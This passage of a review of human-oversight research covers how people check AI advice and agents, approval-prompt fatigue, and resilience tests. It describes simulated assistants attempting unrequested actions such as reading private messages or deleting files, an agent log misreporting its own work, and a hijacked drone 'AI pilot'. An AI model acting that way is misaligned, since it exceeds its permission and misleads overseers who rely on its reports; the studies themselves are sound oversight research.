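In 12 of the 17 reviewed studies, the participants were not experts in the job they were simulating. Students who have practised for half an hour may use an explanation to learn the task, whereas professionals may already know the information in it and have their own habits and sources of information. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in more realistic simulations, including one with ship navigators by van de Merwe and co-workers, have also generally found transparency beneficial. They still advise care where decisions are urgent, as in navigation,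 because a display that improves understanding is of little use if it takes too long to read.

In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which the review describes, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster to faults when their screens showed what the automation was doing to individual components. But when an automated agent ran the whole plant and had its own displays, the operators detected fewer deviations in the process and checked less of the system's information. Showing more about the agent may have drawn their attention away from the plant. A drone operator could likewise study the planner's reasons so closely that she misses what the drones are doing.

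The laboratory task is also easier than the job in ways that favour transparency. In the Western Australian experiments, people had no other tasks and learned after every mission whether the software had been right. They knew it made two kinds of mistake, leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect. The software failed in at least one mission in ten, and usually more. An operator with a good planner might go weeks without seeing a failure, and might never find out about some of the planner's mistakes.

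Above all, participants could find every mistake by comparing the bar charts with the map, because the map was always right. That comparison would not reveal an out-of-date map like the one in the valley.

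## Experiments with people checking AI advice and AI agents

In most of the mission-planner experiments, people could find a mistake by comparing the screen with a map or a message. People who check an AI model's reading of a skin photograph, or an hour of web searches by an AI agent, often have no such easy comparison and may have to redo part of the work to find out whether it is right. Researchers have tested this kind of checking mainly on members of the public, programmers and employees of technology companies. These participants have less training in supervision than drone operators, but they are more like the people who now use AI every day.

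### Why explanations raised agreement

Many researchers justified explainable AI by citing experiments in which people made better decisions when the AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the person alone or the two together. As with the mission planners, people who agree more often with a more accurate AI score higher even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

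Bansal and colleagues removed the AI's advantage in accuracy by using an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

One response was cognitive forcing, which requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance and can improve joint performance even when the interface also gives explanations. But it takes time, and a drone operator who had to sketch her own route before seeing the planner's would use up much of her thirty seconds.

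Another response was to make checking easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that when checking is cumbersome, people put less effort into it or spend longer on it than the task itself would have taken. If so, an explanation is worth reading only when it lets the person judge the AI's work faster than they could do the task themselves.

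Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

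Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI alone with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and the AI again scored 73, but together they reached 90. Across all the experiments, combining the two helped when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. These findings are discouraging for oversight of AI that outperforms its overseers, though the results varied enormously between experiments and most involved choosing from a fixed list.

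The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

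This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result, because agreeing more with a strong AI produces that gain. The finding also comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of the work was associated with better results, even compared with whichever of the two performed better alone. Only three experiments in the earlier collection had fixed such a division in advance.

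### Telling people what a model gets wrong

A designer might warn people about a model's weaknesses before they start, instead of explaining each answer. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom who rated AI predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the image areas that influenced it, and a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model. Some participants saw no examples beforehand. Others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group also saw that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

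The researchers compared people's ratings with the accuracy of the predictions they had seen. The warning slightly affected ratings of individual predictions, mainly compared with the group that had seen no examples. It had no effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been at the start. What people saw beforehand explained about 3 per cent of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust ratings matched the model's accuracy, while the set of 15 cases they received explained about 30 per cent.

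People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, as expected, since they were never told the correct diagnoses. The experiment also recorded ratings rather than decisions, so a participant might have trusted a prediction less and still acted on it. The timing of the warning is more useful to an interface designer. Participants heard about the model's weakness in advance and then had to recognise for themselves which photographs it applied to. An operator who learned in training that airspace maps go out of date would have the same difficulty in the valley, unless the screen reminded her when she had to decide.

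### Reviewing an agent's finished work

AI agents make checking harder because they produce much more to check. Magentic-UI, an experimental system from Microsoft Research, lets a person oversee an agent that uses a web browser. It displays the agent's plan, describes every action and keeps screenshots, so that someone who was away can review the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in such a record. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

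Participants ran three tasks at the same time. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site in five of ten, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

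The failed pizza order shows a limit of any such record. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held two. The log repeated the agent's error, just as a planner's explanation repeats the error in its map.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge whether an agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A short text justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A list gave the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, such as that a ticket price was for a Friday.

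| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. The process may well have been reasonable, since an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price. A flowchart shows the sequence of steps but not a mistake within a step.

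The ranking of the three summaries is much less certain than the percentages make it look. The best and worst differ by six answers, which could plausibly be due to chance. Each summary also came with its own tasks, so the errors in the tasks with the list of requirements may have been easier to find. People spent almost two minutes longer on wrong answers with the list than with the flowchart, and the extra time may explain some of the list's benefit.

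For the last study, the researchers built the list into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it or a yellow question mark if nobody could tell, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. When people correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (*g* = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed, at 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one (*g* = 0.18). But when people missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

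The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 errors with either display, and that the small improvement in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the old display. The study was too small to settle any of this. The plausible range for the gain in speed includes no gain, and the range for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

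The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met got a green tick. A working product would have the same flaw if the agent filled in its own checklist. On the drone operator's screen, a tick beside "airspace clear" would be worse than no checklist if it came from the two-hour-old map. A question mark beside "airspace not checked since 14:10" would give her a reason to check the airspace again.

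### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can check a coding agent's work without relying on its own account, by running the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare visible and silent errors. Thirty-six people, from beginners to advanced programmers, each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic tests fail and produced a comment on the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and passed the tests. Participants could move on only after the tests passed, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

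In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, and the silent defect made the code ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). The share ranged from one in twelve on the hardest task to nine in twelve on the refund task. In 43 cases, participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, and in 34 of these (79 per cent) they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when people had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so it was of very little use for judging whether a defect had been fixed.

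Dissanayake and colleagues report that visible defects were easy to spot, but they do not publish a detection rate or confidence ratings for them. A high detection rate would have been hard to interpret, because participants could not continue until the tests passed. The visible defects were also cruder, and several made the program return nothing, which people might have noticed without a failed test. A fairer comparison would use the same defect in both conditions, with tests that catch it in only one of them.

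The study is more informative about how people missed the silent defects, because the researchers traced what participants did in each case. Lack of effort was seldom the reason, since participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. But often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, without thinking about what might be wrong. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 of the 71 cases, and in five of those they did not see what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

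People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of the difference is probably the time it took to repair the code. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and smartwatch signals didn't reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for defects caught and 3.5 for defects missed. Asking users what they have checked might be a better way to decide whether an interface should slow them down than asking how sure they are.

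A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Results improved more broadly after participants learned halfway through how their first three solutions had done, with the share of silent defects fixed rising from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice could account for some of that improvement. Participants ran extra checks no more often than before, but they targeted them better, and their confidence hardly changed.

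Skill with Python also helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

These studies and those of Magentic-UI suggest that a plausible process reassures people, while a visible failure or an explicit requirement gives them a reason to check. The evidence about plausibility is more convincing, since people in both projects said they accepted wrong work because it seemed plausible. The value of explicit requirements is more doubtful. In the programming study, every participant could reread a brief listing all the requirements at any time, yet participants missed most silent defects. Those who caught them had usually tested a case that a particular requirement ruled out. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not check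 whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this and found that the code failed.

A display might therefore work better if it showed which requirements are still untested, as Dissanayake and colleagues propose. No participant in these experiments used such a display. It would also need tests from a source other than the agent that did the work.

### Agreeing on a plan or taking part in each step

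People can also take part before the agent has finished. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies that differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person had to follow it. The 48 participants used these strategies to supervise agents on live websites.

The agent took fewer problematic actions when it and the person worked from a plan, but planning did much less to help people correct such actions once they were visible. This makes sense if planning works mainly by removing misunderstandings before the agent starts. For example, telling the agent to use a museum's own website instead of a ticket reseller prevents one mistake, but it doesn't help the person notice when the agent picks the wrong day. In an earlier study cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, He and co-workers found that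 involving people in planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

Interviews and comments in the four-strategy study indicated that people stepped in when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, and that having the controls was not enough to prompt them. No strategy scored best on every participant rating, and trust showed the clearest situation-dependent differences.

Pista, a spreadsheet agent, breaks its work into separate actions that a person can inspect and change one at a time. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues had 16 people use both Pista and an ordinary agent. Taking part in each step helped them find errors that a later review would have missed. They also understood the task better and felt that they co-owned the result. This sense of ownership is useful if it makes people take responsibility, but it may also make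 them slower to doubt the spreadsheet.

A spreadsheet suits this approach because each action visibly changes the cells. The sixteen participants also knew they were trying out a new tool, so they would have paid more attention than someone who uses it routinely.

### Approving one action at a time

The largest experiment on checking agents tested how people respond to repeated approval prompts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published it in August 2026 to explain a change to its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

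Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that the automated check would become the default and the experiment supported that change. With this many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain the low figure. The setting is a reason for doubt, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects, so a disastrous command wouldn't have harmed them. Under signal detection theory, someone who sees almost only safe prompts and loses nothing by a mistake does best to approve everything. A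 developer with years of work on the same disk has more reason to read each prompt. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful than usual.

The decline over a session also needs some caution because each tester faced only one dangerous command. The 17 and 5 per cent therefore come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was randomised. Testers who had got through 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Fatigue or habit is still the most likely explanation. It fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on, and a software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

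People did far better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the person's request and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones.

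Part of the gap comes from what counts as a mistake. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 88 per cent of this group allowed. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 per cent of the unrequested actions. They were also much better at telling necessary actions from unrequested ones. They allowed 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unrequested ones, a sensitivity (*d'*) of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers approved safe commands as often as its users do in everyday work, at 97 per cent, their *d'* was about 0.8.

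Several differences could account for this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, whereas a shell command takes some skill to read. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so people met one every few prompts and did not have time to fall into a habit. They had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, which probably made them think about permission. The session took about 11 minutes.

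Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. For one group, an AI model let eight harmless-looking actions through and sent the other ten to the person for approval, including all seven that the person had not requested. People blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, no better than when they saw all 18 actions, so removing routine prompts did not by itself make them check the rest more carefully.

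A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. The rules let few through, because people had chosen "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, but people then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The group that decided on every action individually approved 40 per cent.

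It isn't clear why. People may have felt that writing the rules had already put the matter under control, or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that the assistant was following the rules. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the random assignment had ended. The rule-setting group felt at least as much in control as the other groups, even though it had stopped the fewest unrequested actions. The prompts showed what the assistant was about to do, but people had to remember whether they had asked for it.

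## Experiments that make the machine fail, and how resilience is measured

A programmer who missed a silent defect, or a tester who approved a dangerous command, failed at the first step of resilience, noticing that something is wrong. Most of the experiments so far stopped before the later steps, adapting and recovering. Normal work reveals none of these abilities. Two operators may survey flooded villages for a month with the same results, although only one would know how to replan if the map were wrong. Good systems seldom fail, so researchers inject failures and measure what the people and the machine do next.

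### Adding up the performance lost

The simplest measure adds up the performance that a team loses over time:

loss = sum over all minutes of (normal performance − actual performance)

Suppose normal performance is 100 points. When a failure strikes, one team falls to 40 and recovers steadily to 100 over 10 minutes. Another falls to 70, stays there for 10 minutes and then returns to normal. The first team's shortfall shrinks from 60 points to 0, an average of 30, and the second team's stays at 30, so both lose 300 point-minutes.

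The teams have equal scores but differ in ways that would matter in the valley. The first team spends more than three minutes below 60, and the second never drops that low. If drones can't keep a safe distance from each other below 60, only the first team is in danger. But after nine minutes the first team is at 94, while the second is still at 70 and shows no sign of improving. A small loss can mean either that the team coped well or that the failure was mild, so researchers can compare teams only if they give them the same failure. They also need to look at the depth and timing of the drop as well as the total.

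The psychologists Robert Hoffman and Peter Hancock proposed instead timing how long people take to recognise a problem, work out a new way of doing the job and put it into practice. An interface designer can use these separate times more easily than a total. Slow recognition suggests that the display hides the failure, while a delay in carrying out the new method suggests that the controls make it hard to act.

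### Drone teams with a hidden human pilot

A group at Arizona State University and the Georgia Institute of Technology applied this idea to teams flying a simulated drone. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) analyses two of the group's experiments, with 22 and 30 teams. Each team had a navigator who planned the route, a photographer who took pictures of ground targets, and a pilot who controlled altitude and speed. Communicating by text chat, they tried to photograph between 11 and 20 targets in a 40-minute mission while staying within speed and altitude limits.

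The navigator and photographer were ordinary participants. The experimenters told them that the pilot was an AI, but the pilot was a trained member of the research team who followed a script in another room. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, let the experimenters make the "AI" fail at exact moments, which is difficult with real software. The script copied the limited language ability of an earlier AI pilot, and participants had a crib sheet for communicating with the pilot.

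| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The photographer or pilot lost readings such as altitude or distance to the target | Get the readings from a teammate |
| AI pilot | It kept asking for information it already had, left before the photograph, or misunderstood its instructions | Notice, then repeat the instruction or send it back |
| Display and AI pilot together | The pilot lost readings and also left too early | Agree the right settings with the pilot |
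| Power | The screens went dark one after another over five and a half minutes | Pass on information before the next screen failed |
| One-way communication | The photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, who didn't know | Relay them through the navigator |
| Cyberattack | A hijacked pilot gave false information and flew towards enemy territory | Report it to an intelligence officer |

The first experiment used display failures, AI pilot failures and one cyberattack. Participants completed two long sessions, one or two weeks apart, and faced two failures in nearly every mission after the first. The second experiment added the other failure types and ran five missions in a single session.

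Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, report that the 22 teams coped better with display failures than with failures of the AI pilot. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. A display failure is more explicit, since the person affected has to start asking teammates for readings. The AI pilot's odd behaviour is harder to recognise as a failure. Participants may also have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, so they let it carry on. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the first two agree with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. A blank altitude reading is obvious, but a pilot that turns towards the next target a minute early looks much like one that is working normally.

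### Measuring how a team reorganises

Grimm and colleagues wanted a measure that software could calculate during a mission, without waiting for the final score. Their idea was that a team under pressure changes its pattern of activity, and that the variety in this activity can be measured as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of time the team spends in each state, and the sum runs over all the states. For example, if there are four communication channels and all the activity is in one of them, *p* is 1 for that channel and *H* is 0 bits. If activity is equal across all four, each *p* is 0.25 and *H* is 2 bits. If one channel has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, *H* is about 1.4 bits.

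The real calculation used 39 items that the software recorded every second: nine about messages, nine about the aircraft and 21 about the controls. Each combination of values counted as one state of the whole system, and the researchers calculated entropy over a two-minute window that moved forward one second at a time. They also calculated entropy separately for each of the three groups. When the drone is flying level and nobody is typing, the system passes through few states. If the pilot's altitude reading then disappears, people send messages and change settings, so entropy rises.

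Entropy doesn't measure whether this activity is useful. The software logged when people sent and read messages but not what they wrote, so a photographer who supplied the missing altitude would have the same effect on the score as one who asked what was going on. A second measure, novelty, compares changes in entropy with a prediction based on the team's earlier behaviour. It also doesn't measure usefulness, because an unusual response may be a good improvisation or a sign of confusion.

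The researchers took three time points from each curve, measured from the start of the failure: when the team's activity first became extreme (starting to respond), when it peaked (adapting) and when it was last extreme (recovering). "Extreme" was relative to the team's own activity during that failure, so every failure produced all three time points. The drawback is that even a team that hardly reacted gets a response time.

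### Which measures tracked performance

In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than in routine flying. In the first, it was highest when the AI pilot failed. But good, middling and poor teams showed similar increases, so the amount of reorganisation did not indicate which teams coped.

The timing of reorganisation looked more promising. Grimm and colleagues compared the three times with how efficiently a team photographed the target affected by the failure, whether it got a good photograph, and its score for the whole mission. They conclude that faster reorganisation was associated with greater efficiency in both experiments, but that the links with the other two measures were less consistent. The strongest correlations in the first experiment, for the aircraft's activity during AI pilot failures, were about −0.33, each accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation in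 efficiency.

The detailed results are less encouraging than this conclusion suggests. The first experiment produced 192 correlations, of which 32 were significant, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Of those 32, 25 involved one of the three performance measures. Faster reorganisation went with better performance in 12 of these and with worse performance in 13, though the strongest correlations were in the expected direction. Applying the same measures to the six kinds of failure in the second experiment gives 576 correlations, of which 41 were significant, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The three time measures also tend to be significant together, so the 41 are far from separate findings. However, 29 of the 34 that involved performance were in the expected direction, which favours the method.

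The link between speed and efficiency also varied with the experiment and the type of failure. In the first experiment, it held when the AI pilot failed but not when a display did. In the second, it held for display failures, combined failures, power failures and cyberattacks, but not for the AI pilot's failures, where faster reorganisation went with a lower mission score. No measure was related to how teams handled the one-way communication failure. A designer who wanted a warning light for teams in trouble wouldn't know which activity to monitor until the type of failure was clear.

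The researchers also used a "ground truth resilience score", which is a team's efficiency on the target after the failure minus its efficiency on the target during the failure. One team scored 938 out of 1,000 during a failure and 974 afterwards, a difference of 36. Another scored 622 and then 935, a difference of 313. The second team gets a much higher resilience score because the failure hurt it more. Teams that do badly on both targets get low scores, as do teams that do well on both.

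Grimm and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at both results as well as the difference between them. The most common pattern, seen in 29 teams, was good performance on both targets. Another 19 teams did badly on both, and 9 did badly and then recovered. (These add up to 57, although only 52 teams took part, perhaps because some showed two patterns equally often.) No team coped with the failure and then did badly on the next target. More than half of the cases therefore showed no real drop to recover from, and a measure of recovery alone would have missed the teams that handled the failure best.

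Researchers have started to use the approach elsewhere. In 2022, Yin and co-workers, some from the same group, published a scenario for teams spread across future space operations. Grimm and colleagues cite it as an example of how the method could extend to larger systems. Dividing activity by source should help there because it could show whether a crew reorganised its messages or its controls after a failure. But a larger system also has more correlations to search through. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee called an earlier version of the method promising and wanted more research to develop and validate it.

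### Coaching people to share information

In the second experiment, the researchers also compared three kinds of training, with ten teams in each group. The first group had coordination coaching, in which people learned what their teammates needed to know and when, then flew a practice mission with a pilot that sent information promptly and asked for whatever was late. The second had trust-calibration training, in which the experimenters described the AI pilot as "imperfect" and "still under development", made it respond slowly in practice and encouraged people to keep trying. The third had only the standard training.

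The researchers expected coaching to help mainly with display failures and the warnings to help with failures of the AI pilot. In a separate analysis of the same 30 teams, the coached teams photographed targets faster and overcame more of the AI pilot's failures. The teams that had trust calibration reported trust that held up better over time, but they performed no better than teams with standard training.

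A general warning beforehand made little difference, as in the skin-lesion experiment. The habit of sending and requesting information gives the photographer more chances to find out that the pilot has just misread an altitude. It is also unclear whether the steadier trust was better calibrated, because questionnaire answers alone can't show that.

The flood-survey planner could do some of this coaching while it works. If it displayed the question "Any airspace changes since 14:10?" before proposing the valley, the operator would have a reason to report what she had heard on the radio. None of these experiments tested such a prompt, and the section on approval prompts suggests that people would stop reading it if it appeared before every route.

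The speed of reorganisation did little to explain the effects of training. In coached teams, slower changes in communication during display failures were associated with higher mission scores (correlations of about 0.6), while in teams with trust calibration, faster changes were associated with better results. Ten teams per group are too few to establish why, and Grimm and colleagues say the direction of these effects is hard to predict.

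### Nurses with right and misleading predictions

In the drone experiments, the machine either worked or failed. But a prediction can also be slightly wrong or badly misleading, and people may cope with one and not the other. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, whose work on brittleness appeared earlier, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. In the experiment, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants monitored patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for one who wasn't.

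Each participant assessed ten historical cases, always with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details. For some cases they had no help from AI. For others they saw a predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, or both. The researchers chose cases in which the AI ranged from right to very wrong.

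More accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. This is possible if performance means the gap in concern between patients who need emergency care and those who don't. For example, if a nurse without AI rates her concern at an average of 7 for the first group and 4 for the second, the gap is 3. If misleading predictions change those averages to 4 and 5, she is more worried about the patients who don't need emergency care, and the gap becomes −1, a fall of 133 per cent.

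The notes barely changed this, even when the data they marked didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". In the convoy experiment, by contrast, reasons helped people refuse bad advice. The form of the display may explain part of the difference, since a red bar is quicker to read than several notes, but the experiment didn't compare the red bar with a less prominent prediction. The nurses also had only the patient's record to check the prediction against, with nothing like the convoy commander's messages.

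An average over ordinary cases would hide the collapse. As a rough illustration, suppose right predictions improve performance by 55 per cent and misleading ones worsen it by 100 per cent. If one prediction in twenty is misleading, performance still improves by about 47 per cent on average, and the average effect stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system without learning that its nurses can't recognise when the system is dangerous.

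Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore propose two minimum requirements, which Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises: developers should test people and AI together, and should do so over the whole range from strong to weak AI performance. Developers can learn what a nurse does with a wrong prediction only by testing nurses when the algorithm is wrong. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, similarly say that testing has focused on the performance and reliability of the technology and neglected how it fits in with its operators.

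The Ohio State laboratory calls its method joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they make the task harder step by step and record how well the person and machine do together. Two displays might produce equal results on easy cases, but as the cases get harder, performance might decline gradually with one and collapse with the other. The testers aim to use the shape of the decline to predict performance in cases that nobody tested. These predictions work best when a new problem is a harder version of a tested one, such as a map that is six hours old when the testers stopped at three, and less well when the problem is of a different kind.

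The laboratory's first preliminary design principle is that a machine should show people how its assumptions differ from actual conditions, even when it has no information that they do. This is a demanding requirement. Showing the map's date would be a first step for the flood-survey planner.

The experiment has limits as evidence about hospitals. Most participants were students, and they worked from records, without patients to examine or colleagues to ask. The researchers also built the AI tools for the experiment, though they modelled them on ones in use. Experienced nurses with more sources of information might resist a misleading prediction better, though they would also be busier.

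### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure by drivers who were looking at the right thing, whereas a nurse who follows a wrong prediction may have looked at the wrong part of the screen. The researchers, who worked for Volvo Cars, ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. The car drove itself very reliably for half an hour while the driver supervised. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to intervene to avoid.

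Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent, and even the lower figure would be alarming.

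Victor and colleagues attribute this to expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, probably because the car had handled everything else for 30 minutes. That makes eye tracking a poor test of readiness. A system that checks whether the drone operator is looking at the valley route would count her as attentive even if she assumed the software had detected the helicopter.

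The researchers recommend that automation either not depend on the driver at all or be unmistakably an assistance system in which the driver leads. A reminder to watch the road meets neither condition, because it corrects where drivers look without changing what they expect. For the drone operator, the second design might mean having her choose between routes regularly, so that she doesn't get used to the planner deciding for her.

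The later *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of these drivers to look for behaviour that predicted, before the obstacle appeared, who would crash. It describes three such patterns. If they hold for other drivers, a car could respond before an emergency, which is more useful than measuring recovery afterwards. But with so few drivers, an algorithm can easily fit quirks that other drivers don't share.

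*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving simulator study, helps to show that automation itself slows people's reactions. Drivers reacted later to hazards and came closer to a collision when they supervised an assisted car with their hands off the wheel than when they drove themselves. Most drivers anticipated the hazards when driving manually.

### What a simulation without people can show

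Experiments with cars and nurses are expensive, whereas a computer model can run thousands of missions in an afternoon. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) presents a model in which simulated people and robots do tasks together. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which changes when robots succeed, fail or communicate. Kalluri based the rules for these changes on published research.

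Kalluri checked the model against a meta-analysis of experiments with real people. For four of eight influences on trust, such as the robot's reliability and transparency, the strength of the model's effect was within the published margin of error. The order of the eight effects was also roughly right. Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set some of the model's values, which makes this a weaker test.

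The most striking result is that teams with an unreliable robot ended with the most trust and teams with a very reliable one ended with the least. Kalluri interprets the first case as dangerous overtrust that survives repeated failures. But the five scenarios did not start with equal trust:

| Scenario | Robot's reliability | Trust at the start | Average trust at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
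| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |

Trust rose most with the most reliable robot and least with the least reliable one. The final ranking largely reflects the starting values, and the paper's conclusion would probably have been different if every team had started at 50.

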